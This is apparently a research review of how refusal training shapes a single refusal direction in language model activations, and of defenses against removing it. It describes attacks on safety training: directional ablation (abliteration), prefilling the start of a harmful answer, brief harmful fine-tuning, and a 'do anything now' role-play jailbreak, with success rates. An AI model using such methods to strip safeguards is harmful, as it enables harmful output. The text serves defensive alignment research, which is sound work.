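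A gradient also isn't the same thing as a change in activations. Training adjusts weights, and the activations move as a result. If $D_i$ is the matrix of derivatives of example $i$'s activation with respect to the weights, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, one small step on that example changes its activation by approximately

$$\Delta h_i \approx -\eta\, D_i D_i^\top g_i$$

The product $D_i D_i^\top$ can stretch the gradient along some directions and shrink it along others. Labunets measured the change directly by taking one step on a single example with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, recording how the activations moved, and restoring the weights before the next example. From layer 15 to layer 7, the stable rank of these realized updates fell slightly rather than doubling, to 0.83 times its value on average, with a range of 0.70 to 1.09. In the later fine-tuning experiment, it rose slightly.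 In both cases, most of the variety at the last layer also appeared in the middle of the network.

### When the direction appears, and what training does to it

The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo 2 at several stages of training. Labunets estimated a refusal direction at each stage from 60 prompts in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The base model, trained only to predict text, seldom refused, and ablating the direction had almost no effect. After supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, the model refused nearly all the prompts, and ablating the direction suppressed some of those refusals. The direction then stayed almost the same through training on human or automated preferences and two further stages, up to the final model.

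So the direction that controls refusal appears along with refusal training, as the argument predicts. But ablation removed considerably more refusals after preference training than before it, even though the stable ranks of the activations largely overlapped. Something other than stable rank must have made the later models more vulnerable. The stages differ in data, training objective and length, so the comparison can't isolate a cause.

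Labunets next tested whether a training step on a refusal moves activations along the refusal direction. The test used seven sets of 60 prompts and three kinds of target: the model's own refusals, the answers it gave after ablation, and random English tokens. Labunets compared the realized updates with the refusal residuals (each harmful prompt's activation minus the average activation on harmless prompts).

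At layer 7, steps on refusals moved activations toward the refusal direction, and steps on the other two kinds of target moved them away from it. The updates also had stable ranks close to those of the residuals, about 1 to 3. The main axis of the updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction. The match is partial, but random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

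Labunets also subtracted the averages and compared the remaining directions in which the updates and residuals varied. At layer 15, these directions overlapped more for refusals than for either of the other targets. At layer 7, the overlap was lower, depended mainly on the set of prompts, and was about as high for random words as for refusals. So in the layers where ablation works, the evidence for a link comes much more from the averages than from the variation around them.

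Even the average push has another explanation, because all these steps started from the finished model, which already had a direction that raises the probability of "I". A training step on "I" would push along that direction however it had formed, and a step on nearly any other word would push the opposite way. The match therefore shows that further refusal training would reinforce the existing direction. To show that first-word gradients created it, a researcher would need to track the updates from the base model onward.

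### Varied openings and weaker ablation

The experiment with random phrase pools used the same prompts and weights throughout, so the residuals did not change. It therefore could not test whether varied openings protect a model from ablation. Labunets tested that in two other ways.

The first experiment again used the frozen model but selected different prompts for each setting. It used nine groups of 80 WildJailbreak prompts that the model refused. The number of distinct first tokens in the dataset's paired refusals ranged from 1 to 16 across groups. Groups with more distinct first tokens had residuals with higher stable rank in the middle and late layers, but not in the early ones. In groups with higher stable rank, ablation increased harmful answers less and removed slightly fewer refusals.

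The prompts may explain all of this. The dataset's response can affect the activation at the end of the prompt only through what the model learned if it had trained on the same examples. The model's own openings also varied much less than the dataset's. The WildJailbreak refusals may begin differently for different kinds of request. If so, a group with 16 openings would also cover more topics or styles of attack, and that variety in the requests would spread out the residuals. This experiment supports a link between stable rank and resistance to ablation, but it is weak evidence that openings cause either one.

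The fine-tuning experiment removes this confound by keeping the prompts fixed. Labunets took 40 harmless chemistry questions that the model normally answers and trained five copies of it to refuse them. The copies differed only in how many different first tokens their refusals used: 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16, with each token used about equally often. By the formula above, the stable ranks of the targets would be 1, 4, 8, 10 and 13.3. The last two are lower than 12 and 16 because 40 refusals can't be divided evenly among 12 or 16 tokens.

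The copies learned at different speeds, so Labunets compared each one at its first saved checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the questions. The residuals had higher stable rank in the copies trained on more openings, most clearly in the middle and late layers. Ablating the difference-in-means direction from layer 8 also reduced the refusal rate less in those copies. These results are the best evidence for the argument because the copies differed by design only in the wording of their refusals.

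Copies with the same refusal rate may have had different amounts of training, and the effect of ablation changed during training, so Labunets tracked two of the copies step by step. With 8 openings, ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 0.55. With 16 openings, the effect had two smaller peaks, the higher at 0.375. The copy with more openings was less vulnerable even when ablation affected it most. But the test used only 40 questions, so these peaks represent 22 and 15 lost refusals, and a gap of seven could easily shrink if the experiment were repeated.

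In both copies, the effect of ablation peaked and then faded, although the openings in the training data stayed the same. Longer training therefore also seems to have protected refusal. The released models, however, became more vulnerable with further training. Neither pattern follows from the first-token argument, so the variety of openings is at most one of several influences on how well ablation works.

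### Is the first token enough?

The derivation counts only the first token of each refusal, whereas ordinary fine-tuning sums the loss over all of them. This omission is probably minor for stock refusals. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that safety gradients stay concentrated on early tokens because a model without safety training already tends to continue a refusal once it has started one. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that a few opening words were enough to prevent most harmful answers from such a model. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive gradients from many terms of the loss.

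However, small gradients on 200 later tokens may add up to a considerable one. The first-token account is also least useful for explaining extended refusals, because their opening words don't indicate a refusal.

A direction that training builds through the first tokens of replies might control only the first token. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found such a case in Qwen3-1.7B. When the model declined a factual question for lack of knowledge, its reply nearly always began "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei passed the direction separating these replies from wrong answers through the unembedding, and the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as".

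Kazei then added this direction to the activation at the end of 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. When the added vector was slightly shorter than the activation, 97% of the new replies opened like refusals, but only 30% went on to refuse. The rest opened with something like "As of 2024" and then gave an answer. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its activations, produced refusals about equally often. Subtracting the direction on questions the model had declined turned most of the replies into wrong answers.

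The direction therefore controlled how the reply began, and the rest of the reply followed from that. It came from the last layers and was for a different kind of refusal, whereas the direction in OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct works best from layers 7 to 10. But the experiments on OLMo do not rule out the same explanation. If a direction mainly raises the probability of "I", a model with 16 ways to begin a refusal would still refuse after the direction is removed, because it has 15 other openings left.

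### Shared openings or shared meaning

Refusals share content as well as opening words, and shared content can also produce a common shift in activations, as *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows. The researchers compared activations before and after fine-tuning on the first five tokens of unrelated web text, using 33 fine-tuned models built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The average difference still reflected the training topic. When they added this difference to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about cake.

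Their explanation resembles the first-token argument. If every training example is about cake, the model can lower its loss by shifting all its activations toward cake, whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the component of the activations along the shift with the original model's values. Predictions on the training data got worse in all three models tested, and predictions on unrelated text improved in two of them. Mixing in one unrelated document for every ten training documents greatly weakened the shift.

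This makes it more plausible that repetition in the training data leaves a concentrated trace, including in larger models than the one Labunets used. But it also suggests a limit to what varied openings can achieve. Forty refusals with 16 different openings all still decline to answer, and that shared meaning alone could produce a common direction. This may be why ablation still removed up to 0.375 of the refusal rate in the copy with 16 openings. The chemistry datasets also contained only refusals, whereas real fine-tuning mixes them with many ordinary answers.

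The experiment by Liu and colleagues does not separate wording from meaning either. When they raised the share of safety data in the fine-tuning of Llama-3.2-1B from 0% to 40%, false refusals of harmless requests rose from 63% to 84%, and the main directions of the model's activations moved away from those of the model trained without safety data. They attribute this to repetitive wording, but they varied the number of refusals, not how the refusals began. Their proposed remedy is no clearer as evidence, because they describe it as a penalty on activations that vary mostly along a few directions, but the formula they give rewards such activations.

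### A direction the model already had

The fine-tuning result has another possible explanation. The model that learned to refuse chemistry questions had already learned to refuse harmful requests, usually starting with "I". Training it to open a refusal with a familiar word could connect chemistry to the existing refusal direction, which a single ablation removes. Unfamiliar openings would fit that mechanism less well, so the model might have to build new mechanisms. Varied openings would then weaken ablation because they are unfamiliar, even if the spread of the gradients had no effect.

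A researcher could separate these explanations by taking the base model, in which Labunets found no working refusal direction, and training it to start every refusal with the same unusual words. If repetition is the cause, ablation should remove refusal from that model as easily as from one trained to start refusals with "I".

For the ablation, Labunets estimated each prompt set's direction from the same prompts used to test it. This favors the attack, so a direction borrowed from unrelated prompts can't explain why the copies with more openings resisted it. But the test doesn't show how well any of these directions would work on new requests. As the residuals of the 40 prompts spread out, their average also becomes a noisier estimate of what they share, and that alone could weaken the ablation.

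Labunets tested only difference-in-means directions, one at a time. Ablating a direction optimized for its effect on refusal, like those of Wollschläger and colleagues, might still have switched off refusal in the copy with 16 openings. The weaker effect of ablation in that copy therefore does not show that control of refusal had spread over more directions.

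## Longer refusals that give reasons

Labunets changed only how short refusals began. Abu Shairah and colleagues had earlier rewritten the whole refusal and found a much larger effect. Ablating one direction lowered the refusal rate by at most 9 percentage points in their models, compared with about 80 in the standard versions. But their refusals were longer, gave reasons, declined later and opened with different words, and any of these changes could explain the smaller drop.

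### Three models before and after ablation

Abu Shairah and colleagues suspected that short, formulaic refusals leave a concentrated trace in a model's activations, which an attacker can find and remove. They collected 4,289 harmful prompts from four public datasets and had GPT-4o write a longer refusal for each one. Each refusal was 67 to 195 words long and included a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical reason. The researchers added 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers, so that the models would keep answering harmless requests, and fine-tuned three chat models on the mixture.

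They then attacked the standard and extended versions of each model with the permanent form of directional ablation, known as abliteration. For each model, they picked a new direction from many candidates, much as Arditi and colleagues had. They chose the one that lowered refusal most while keeping more than 70% of the responses coherent. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, judged the answers to 550 harmful questions.

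The table gives values before and after ablation. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | Refusal (%) | Coherence (%) | MMLU (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, standard | 100.0 → 20.7 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 47.5 → 46.8 | 14.1 → 18.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, extended | 100.0 → 92.7 | 100.0 → 89.1 | 46.4 → 41.8 | 16.7 → 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, standard | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 65.6 → 64.0 | 21.6 → 22.4 |
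| Qwen2.5-3B, extended | 100.0 → 90.9 | 100.0 → 98.7 | 65.0 → 64.5 | 23.7 → 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, standard | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 60.9 → 59.6 | 24.1 → 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, extended | 100.0 → 96.7 | 100.0 → 96.2 | 59.6 → 54.4 | 26.7 → 49.5 |

Fine-tuning lowered MMLU scores by at most 1.3 points. Ablation harmed two of the extended models more than their standard versions. It lowered the MMLU score of the extended Llama-2-7B by 4.6 points and that of the extended Qwen2.5-1.5B by 5.2, and it nearly doubled the Qwen model's perplexity. Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that refusal had become more entangled with the models' general abilities.

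Qwen2.5-3B doesn't fit that conclusion well. Its extended version lost only 0.5 MMLU points, less than the standard version did, and still refused 90.9% of the questions. The method of choosing directions could also explain the damage in the other two models. If no candidate stops refusal without damaging the model, the rule selects whichever one lowers refusal most, even if it does so by disrupting the model in general. Across candidates, those that lowered refusal more also tended to lower MMLU and raise perplexity, which fits either explanation.

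The refusal rates are also an indirect measure, because the judge sorted answers into safe and unsafe, so garbled text could count as a refusal. This can't account for the main result. If coherence was measured on the same answers, at most 11% of those from the ablated extended Llama-2 were incoherent, which leaves a refusal rate of at least 82%. A second classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, gave rates of 89% to 95% for the three ablated extended models. But it also checks for unsafe content, so neither classifier reliably distinguishes a refusal from a harmless overview.

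### The distance between harmful and harmless prompts

To explain the resistance, Abu Shairah and colleagues averaged each model's final-layer activations on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts, then measured the distance between the two averages. They report the drops in this distance in raw units, but the starting distances differ between models, so percentages are easier to compare.

| Model | Standard | Extended |
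|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 112.0 → 83.3 (−26%) | 74.6 → 61.0 (−18%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100.9 → 67.0 (−34%) | 79.6 → 71.9 (−10%) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.3 → 47.5 (−38%) | 75.0 → 65.0 (−13%) |

Their explanation is that extended models can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones after ablation. In Llama-2, however, the distance between the two kinds of prompt fell by 26% in the standard model and 18% in the extended one, a small difference compared with that in refusal rates, which fell by 79 and 7 points. Even after ablation, the distance in the standard model (83.3) is larger than it was in the extended model before ablation (74.6), yet the standard model refuses only a fifth of the harmful questions. This comparison is rough because fine-tuning may have changed the overall scale of the activations, but a large distance is clearly not enough to make a model refuse.

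The smaller starting distance may simply reflect the new format. At the final layer, a standard model is about to write "I" after a harmful prompt and something else after a harmless one, whereas an extended model is often about to name the topic after either kind of prompt. That would bring the averages closer together, although the distance barely changed in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

These distances also cannot show whether refusal is spread over many directions, because the difference between two averages is always a single vector. Abu Shairah and colleagues did not measure stable rank or remove several directions at once. Their claim that extended refusals disperse the safety signal across many dimensions rests mainly on the models' resistance to the removal of a single direction.

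### Which ingredient did the work?

In October 2025, Abu Shairah and colleagues added an experiment that tests some parts of the extended refusals separately. They trained three more versions of Qwen2.5-3B, each on only one part, and ablated a direction from each model.

| Training responses | Refusal after ablation (%) |
|---|---|
| Overview, refusal and reason | 90.9 |
| Ethical reason only | 86.2 |
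| Neutral overview only | 81.1 |
| Refusal sentence only | 17.8 |
| None (standard model) | 15.1 |

The version trained on refusal sentences was hardly more resistant than the standard model, so extra safety training on thousands of harmful prompts is not enough by itself. The version trained on ethical reasons kept most of its resistance without an explicit refusal, so delaying the refusal isn't necessary. The version trained on neutral overviews also kept most of its resistance, even though the overviews gave no ethical reasons.

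Length or opening words could still explain the difference. Both parts that worked are probably longer than the refusal sentence. They also open differently, at least in the paper's phishing example, where the overview begins with "Email spoofing", the ethical reason with "Spoofing email addresses", and the refusal sentence with "I'm sorry".

The variety of openings alone might therefore predict the whole pattern, though this is an inference that the study did not test. If refusals open with the topic, their first tokens vary almost as much as the prompts do, and the first-token account predicts a less concentrated training signal. For example, if the most common first token began 2% of the refusals, the stable rank of the targets would be 50, well above the maximum of 16 in Labunets's experiments. But Abu Shairah and colleagues do not report how often each opening occurs, and GPT-4o may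 have started many overviews with a common word such as "The".

The 81.1% could instead come from answers that are safe but aren't refusals. The model trained only on overviews was never trained to decline. If asked how to spoof an email address, it could describe what spoofing is, and the judge would rate that answer safe. Ablation might remove the model's tendency to decline but leave its learned tendency to answer harmful questions with general information. The same tendency could account for some of the full model's 90.9%. Counting how many of the ablated model's answers contain an explicit refusal would show whether this explanation is right.

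### Long answers with a stock opening

Two controls would separate the effect of length from that of opening words: long refusals that all begin with the same phrase, and short refusals that begin in many ways. The chemistry experiment by Labunets comes close to the second. Even the copy with 16 openings lost far more of its refusals to ablation than the extended models did, which suggests that varied openings provide only part of the protection. But the two studies used different models and requests, and Labunets trained on 40 refusals, while the other study used 4,289.

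In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) built long refusals with a stock opening, but their aim was to study why models reject harmless requests. They started with 256 harmful prompts, each paired with a response that refused and then explained why. They had a language model rewrite the responses in several formats while keeping the reasons nearly the same. They mixed each set with 1,024 ordinary examples and fine-tuned four base models, which had no earlier safety training. Then they asked the models harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon.

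These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on XSTest, a standard set of such questions:

| Format of the 256 safety responses | Harmless questions answered (%) |
|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44 |
| One of 15 refusal sentences, then reasons | 55 |
| Reasons, then refusal | 60 |
| Reasons only | 71 |

All five versions complied with only 2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, so the differences did not come from weaker safety on direct requests. Adding "Thank you for asking!" to every set of reasons lowered the share of harmless questions answered from 71% to 44%, even though the phrase doesn't refuse anything. Varying the refusal sentence or moving it to the end undid part of the effect. Kim and Kim also report that the advantage of reasons alone persisted when they controlled for length.

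The model trained to give a stock refusal before its reasons was more certain of its first token than the model trained only on reasons, both on harmful prompts and on harmless ones that looked suspicious. The researchers also removed words from 79 XSTest questions to find which words most affected each model's reply. In the model trained only on reasons, the most influential words were meaningful parts of the question in 78 cases. In the model with the stock refusal, they were meaningful parts in 7 cases and isolated risky words in 48.

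Another experiment ties the effect to particular words. Kim and Kim added the stock refusal only to the roughly 51 training responses whose prompts contained a chosen keyword. When the keyword was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless "shoot" questions, down from 88%, while its answers to "drug" and "steal" questions did not change. It answered fewer "money" questions in every version, so the effect was not always this specific.

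These results make it more likely that a repeated opening changes what a model learns, even when the reasons stay the same. Kim and Kim did not ablate any directions, so the results do not show how many control the behavior. Ablating directions in the models trained with "Thank you for asking!" and in those trained with 15 refusal sentences would provide much of the missing comparison.

### Safety training a few tokens deep

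Extended refusals also move the decision to decline further into the response. This connects them to the 2024 finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens a model writes. To measure this, they paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers and compared a chat model with its base model at every token $k$ of those answers:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

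The KL divergence between the chat model and the base model is zero when both assign the same probabilities to the next token. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have.

The chain rule of probability shows how training can stop there. For a harmful answer $h$ with first token $h_1$,

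$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can push the product to zero by making the first factor zero, even if the second stays at 1. Ordinary training does little to change the second factor. People who write example refusals do not begin them with half of a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own responses, and once these reliably open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful continuation that could be penalized.

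An attacker can exploit this by writing the start of the answer for the model. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when given the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40. Fine-tuning could also easily undo the training. Six steps on 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were again in the first tokens.

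Qi and colleagues' remedy was to train on what they call safety recovery examples. Each contains a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and then a refusal $r$. The loss covers only the refusal:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

In half the cases $k$ was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100. After training on 256 such examples mixed with ordinary ones, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 2.8% of the time after 5 harmful tokens and 4.5% after 40. An automated search for prompt endings that make the model comply succeeded on 19.0% of AdvBench requests, down from 65.6%. The model's general helpfulness hardly changed.

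They also tested a fine-tuning loss that strongly limits changes to the first five tokens. After training on the 100 harmful examples with this loss, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% after standard fine-tuning.

Recovery examples delay the refusal without changing its wording. That makes them a useful comparison for extended refusals, but Qi and colleagues did not test them against directional ablation.

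### What later work added

Extended refusals had some of the same benefits as recovery examples. Abu Shairah and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B with a role-playing prompt that tells the model it can "do anything now". The attack succeeded 53.7% of the time against the standard version and 9.3% of the time against the extended one. The extended version also refused more than 90% of harmful requests after 1,400 steps of fine-tuning on harmless data, while the standard version deteriorated within a few hundred steps. But the researchers did not repeat these tests on the model trained only on refusal sentences, so the extra safety training might explain both gains.

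Changing the training procedure can also deepen the effect of safety training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference training with a staged version. Staged training raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens between tokens 20 and 100 of unsafe responses from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) combines harmful openings like those in recovery examples with random ablation of the refusal direction during training. Leaving out the harmful openings made Llama-3-8B-Instruct less resistant to automated prompt attacks.

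A model that continues a harmful answer may still represent the answer as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of a response. A linear probe at these tokens could distinguish harmful responses from harmless ones, and the distinction became clearer as the response got longer. The signal was much weaker at the response's own tokens. Shallow safety training therefore seems to limit a model's use of its harm assessment more than its ability to make one.

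In the revised paper, Abu Shairah and colleagues say that extended refusals spread the refusal signal across multiple token positions, and *Fool's Gold* (2026), which proposes another defense for open models, says the same. Even if this is right, it doesn't explain why the refusals resist ablation, because ablation removes a direction at every position. For refusal to survive, the model must represent it along some other direction in at least some positions.

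### Removing more than one direction

No published study appears to have tested extended refusals against the removal of several directions. Labunets also ablated only one direction at a time, and thinks varied refusals alone are unlikely to be a complete defense.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, developed a method that could be adapted for this test. They find a direction that controls refusal, remove it from the activations, and train the model to refuse without it. Then they find another direction, remove both, and train again. After several rounds, the models had multiple directions that could each support refusal, and six kinds of jailbreak prompt succeeded 1.6% of the time on average.

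Most of the models were trained on their own ordinary refusals, so refusal can be spread over several directions without a new output format. Coalson and Hong found that responses written by other models, which differ in tone and structure, made it harder for new refusal mechanisms to develop. This is some evidence against the idea that unfamiliar wording alone is enough to produce them, although their training differs greatly from ordinary fine-tuning.

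A model can also resist ablation because its refusal direction is hard to find. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits a model's weights so that the usual refusal signal appears as random vectors, and adjusts later weights to read them correctly. The edit involves no fine-tuning or new wording. On Gemma-2-9B, it raised a refusal score after ablation from −16.0 to −1.3 (higher means more refusal), but accuracy on a set of math problems fell from 56% to 34%. Truong compared this method with four other defenses, but not with extended refusals.

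Extended refusals may hide the direction in a similar way. Abu Shairah and colleagues looked for it only at the end of the prompt, when the model is about to write a neutral overview. A direction that controls refusal might be easier to find at the end of that overview, just before the model declines.

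## Training a model to explain before it decides

In an extended refusal, the reasons come both before and after the verdict. A model can also learn to write out its reasoning before it gives any verdict, and this order could affect how it refuses. The model learns to produce different tokens right after the prompt, so it may represent refusal along different directions, or in different layers and components. The reasoning also becomes part of the model's input before it declines, so the decision may depend partly on what the model wrote.

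### An opening that every response shares

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, built a dataset that pairs harmful requests and ordinary instructions with written reasoning, placed between two markers before the reply. After training on safety examples with reasoning, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 7.6% of jailbreak prompts on average, compared with 26.0% after training on safety examples without reasoning.

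They suspected that ordinary refusals involve hardly any reasoning. To test this, they took the first 11 layers of existing chat models and switched off the 10% of attention heads whose outputs best predicted whether an answer to a reasoning question was true. Probes could then no longer distinguish true answers from false ones, but they still distinguished safe answers from unsafe ones almost perfectly. This result fits their suspicion but is weak evidence for it, because nearly every head in the network could already distinguish safe from unsafe, so losing a few would hardly matter.

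In this format, a response opens with the same marker whether the user wants malware or a recipe. That changes what the first-token argument predicts. With stock refusals, harmful and harmless prompts have different first tokens as targets, which pushes their activations apart. If both groups have the marker $m$ as their target, the average push on harmful prompts minus the average push on harmless ones is

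$$\big(w_m - \overline{Wp}_{\text{harmful}}\big) - \big(w_m - \overline{Wp}_{\text{harmless}}\big) = \overline{Wp}_{\text{harmless}} - \overline{Wp}_{\text{harmful}}$$

The target's vector cancels, and the remainder also vanishes once the model has learned to predict the marker after every prompt, because both averages then approach $w_m$. Training on the first token therefore creates no lasting pressure to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Training on later tokens still does, because the model soon has to write whether the request is safe or harmful, and attention heads at those positions read from the prompt. If first tokens concentrate refusal, a model trained this way should have a different refusal direction, probably one that builds up less abruptly.

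### Three versions of three models

The closest experimental test is the September 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues. They fine-tuned all the weights of the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, each in three ways. Plain supervised fine-tuning used ordinary responses. Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning used responses preceded by reasoning. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) trained the model to prefer one of two responses to the same prompt.

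Plain and reasoning-augmented supervised training used the same 20,000 prompts from Hu and colleagues: 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs a rejected response for every prompt, so the researchers matched the safety prompts with the larger collection they came from. This gave ORPO 11,179 prompts, fewer than 20,000 but almost three times the number of safety prompts in the other sets. Differences between ORPO and the other methods may therefore come from the data. This is less of a concern when comparing the two supervised methods, since they used the same prompts.

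Reasoning-augmented training made the models safer on some tests but not others. On StrongREJECT, which presents harmful requests directly and through six kinds of jailbreak, it lowered the rate of harmful answers from 34.3% to 6.7% in Llama and from 31.0% to 7.9% in Gemma. On 2,000 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, the differences were much smaller, and in Qwen the rate was about the same for both methods. All three reasoning-trained models also refused fewer harmless questions. Gemma refused 36.0% of the XSTest questions after plain training and 0.8% after reasoning-augmented training. ORPO gave the lowest rates of harmful answers in all three models.

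### A refusal direction that builds up gradually

Nguyen and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction at each layer from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In all three models, the directions from plain training and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning-augmented training. Resampling the prompts barely changed the directions in most layers, so noise probably doesn't explain this difference.

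They also measured how strong the direction was at each layer. Activations usually get longer as components add to the residual stream, so a raw distance between two averages would grow even if the harmful and harmless prompts were no easier to tell apart. The researchers therefore divided the distance by the average length of the activations:

$$\text{strength}_\ell = \frac{\lVert r_\ell \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\lVert h_\ell(x_i^{\text{harmful}})\rVert + \lVert h_\ell(x_i^{\text{harmless}})\rVert\big)}$$

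In Llama and Qwen, after either plain training or ORPO, the strength peaked somewhere between layers 22 and 30 and declined in later layers. After reasoning-augmented training, it rose gradually through the network without a sharp peak. Gemma was an exception, as its reasoning-trained version had one cluster of strong layers at 24 to 26 and another at 36 and 37.

The Gemma and Qwen versions trained on reasoning write the opening marker after both harmful and harmless prompts, so their activations at the end of the prompt do not need to encode whether the next word is "I". This could explain why their refusal directions differ from those of the other versions. The explanation fits Llama less well, because Llama often skipped the reasoning and opened with "I cannot", like an ordinary chat model, when it received a direct harmful request, the kind of prompt used to compute the direction. Yet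 Llama's direction also differed from the others and built up gradually, so reasoning-augmented training seems to have changed how this model represents refusal even when it writes no reasoning.

A gradual rise also has more than one possible cause. Many layers may each add a little to the refusal signal, or the signal may be complete early on while other information in the residual stream shrinks relative to it. Removing the direction from a few layers at a time would help distinguish these cases, but the study did not include directional ablation.

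### One block with most of the effect

Activation patching gave a less distributed picture. Nguyen and colleagues ran each model on a harmful prompt, replaced one component's output with its output on a harmless prompt, and measured the change in $m$, the difference between the logits of the likeliest refusal token and the likeliest compliance token:

$$\Delta = \frac{m(\text{patched}) - m(\text{harmful})}{m(\text{harmless}) - m(\text{harmful})}$$

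A value of 1 means the replacement makes the model respond as it would to the harmless prompt, so refusal depended on that component. A negative value means the replacement strengthens refusal, so the component was suppressing it.

In the reasoning-trained Llama, which has 32 layers, replacing the output of the MLP block in layer 31 moved the model nine tenths of the way from refusing to complying, an effect of +0.90. After plain training, the largest effect of any component was −0.33, from an attention head in layer 30.

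The researchers resampled the prompt pairs 1,000 times to see how stable the ranking of components was. A rank correlation of 1 means every resample gives the same order.

| Model | Training | Component with the largest effect | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain | Attention head, layer 30 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasoning-augmented | MLP, layer 31 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ORPO | MLP, layer 29 | 0.63 |
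| Gemma-2-9B | Plain | MLP, layer 40 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Reasoning-augmented | MLP, layer 39 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-2-9B | ORPO | MLP, layer 38 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-8B | Plain | MLP, layer 32 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning-augmented | MLP, layer 31 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-8B | ORPO | MLP, layer 32 | 0.87 |

Gemma's correlations were low after plain training and ORPO because all the components tested had similar effects, between +0.24 and +0.47, so small changes in the prompts reordered them. After reasoning-augmented training, the effects were less even. The MLP block in layer 39 had an effect of −0.44, the one in layer 37 had +0.25, and the attention heads had almost none. By this measure, reasoning made refusal in Gemma more concentrated.

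In Llama, refusal was distributed across layers but concentrated in one component, the layer 31 block. That block may only be passing on what earlier layers computed, and the test favored late components. Nguyen and colleagues tested individual components only in the five layers where replacing the whole activation had the largest effect, all of them late, so a block in layer 12 could not have ranked first whatever its role.

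The sign of the effect also differs between models. The dominant block supported refusal in Llama but opposed it in Gemma and Qwen, where the effect was −0.36. The score may suit those two models poorly because it compares a refusal token with a compliance token, and the reasoning-trained Gemma and Qwen start their responses with neither. The researchers removed the reasoning from the responses to identify refusals, but that does not change what the model predicts at the end of the prompt. Llama's result is easier to interpret because Llama often refuses immediately.

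### Steering the trained models

If reasoning-augmented training spreads refusal over many layers, steering a few of them might have little effect. Nguyen and colleagues steered Gemma and Qwen toward refusal at the five layers where the refusal direction was strongest and, separately, at the five where patching had the largest effect. They tested the steering on 250 WildJailbreak prompts and used 200 MMLU questions to check whether it damaged general ability. The table compares results without steering to results at a steering strength of 20.

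| Model and training | Layers steered | Harmful answers (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, plain | Strongest direction | 43.2 → 35.2 | 52.5 → 53.0 |
| Gemma, plain | Largest patching effect | 43.2 → 39.6 | 53.5 → 55.5 |
| Gemma, reasoning-augmented | Strongest direction | 36.0 → 17.2 | 43.0 → 42.5 |
| Gemma, reasoning-augmented | Largest patching effect | 38.0 → 32.8 | 41.0 → 40.5 |
| Qwen, plain | Strongest direction | 32.8 → 5.6 | 59.0 → 30.0 |
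| Qwen, plain | Largest patching effect | 31.2 → 20.4 | 58.5 → 59.0 |
| Qwen, reasoning-augmented | Both (the sets coincide) | 32.4 → 30.8 | 64.5 → 59.0 |

Reasoning-augmented training made Gemma easier to steer and Qwen almost impossible to steer. The researchers suggest that Gemma's written reasoning may amplify the intervention, because a small push early on changes what the model writes about the request, and that text then influences the answer. In Qwen, the direction was strongest in layers 31 to 35 of 36, which leaves few later layers to act on the change.

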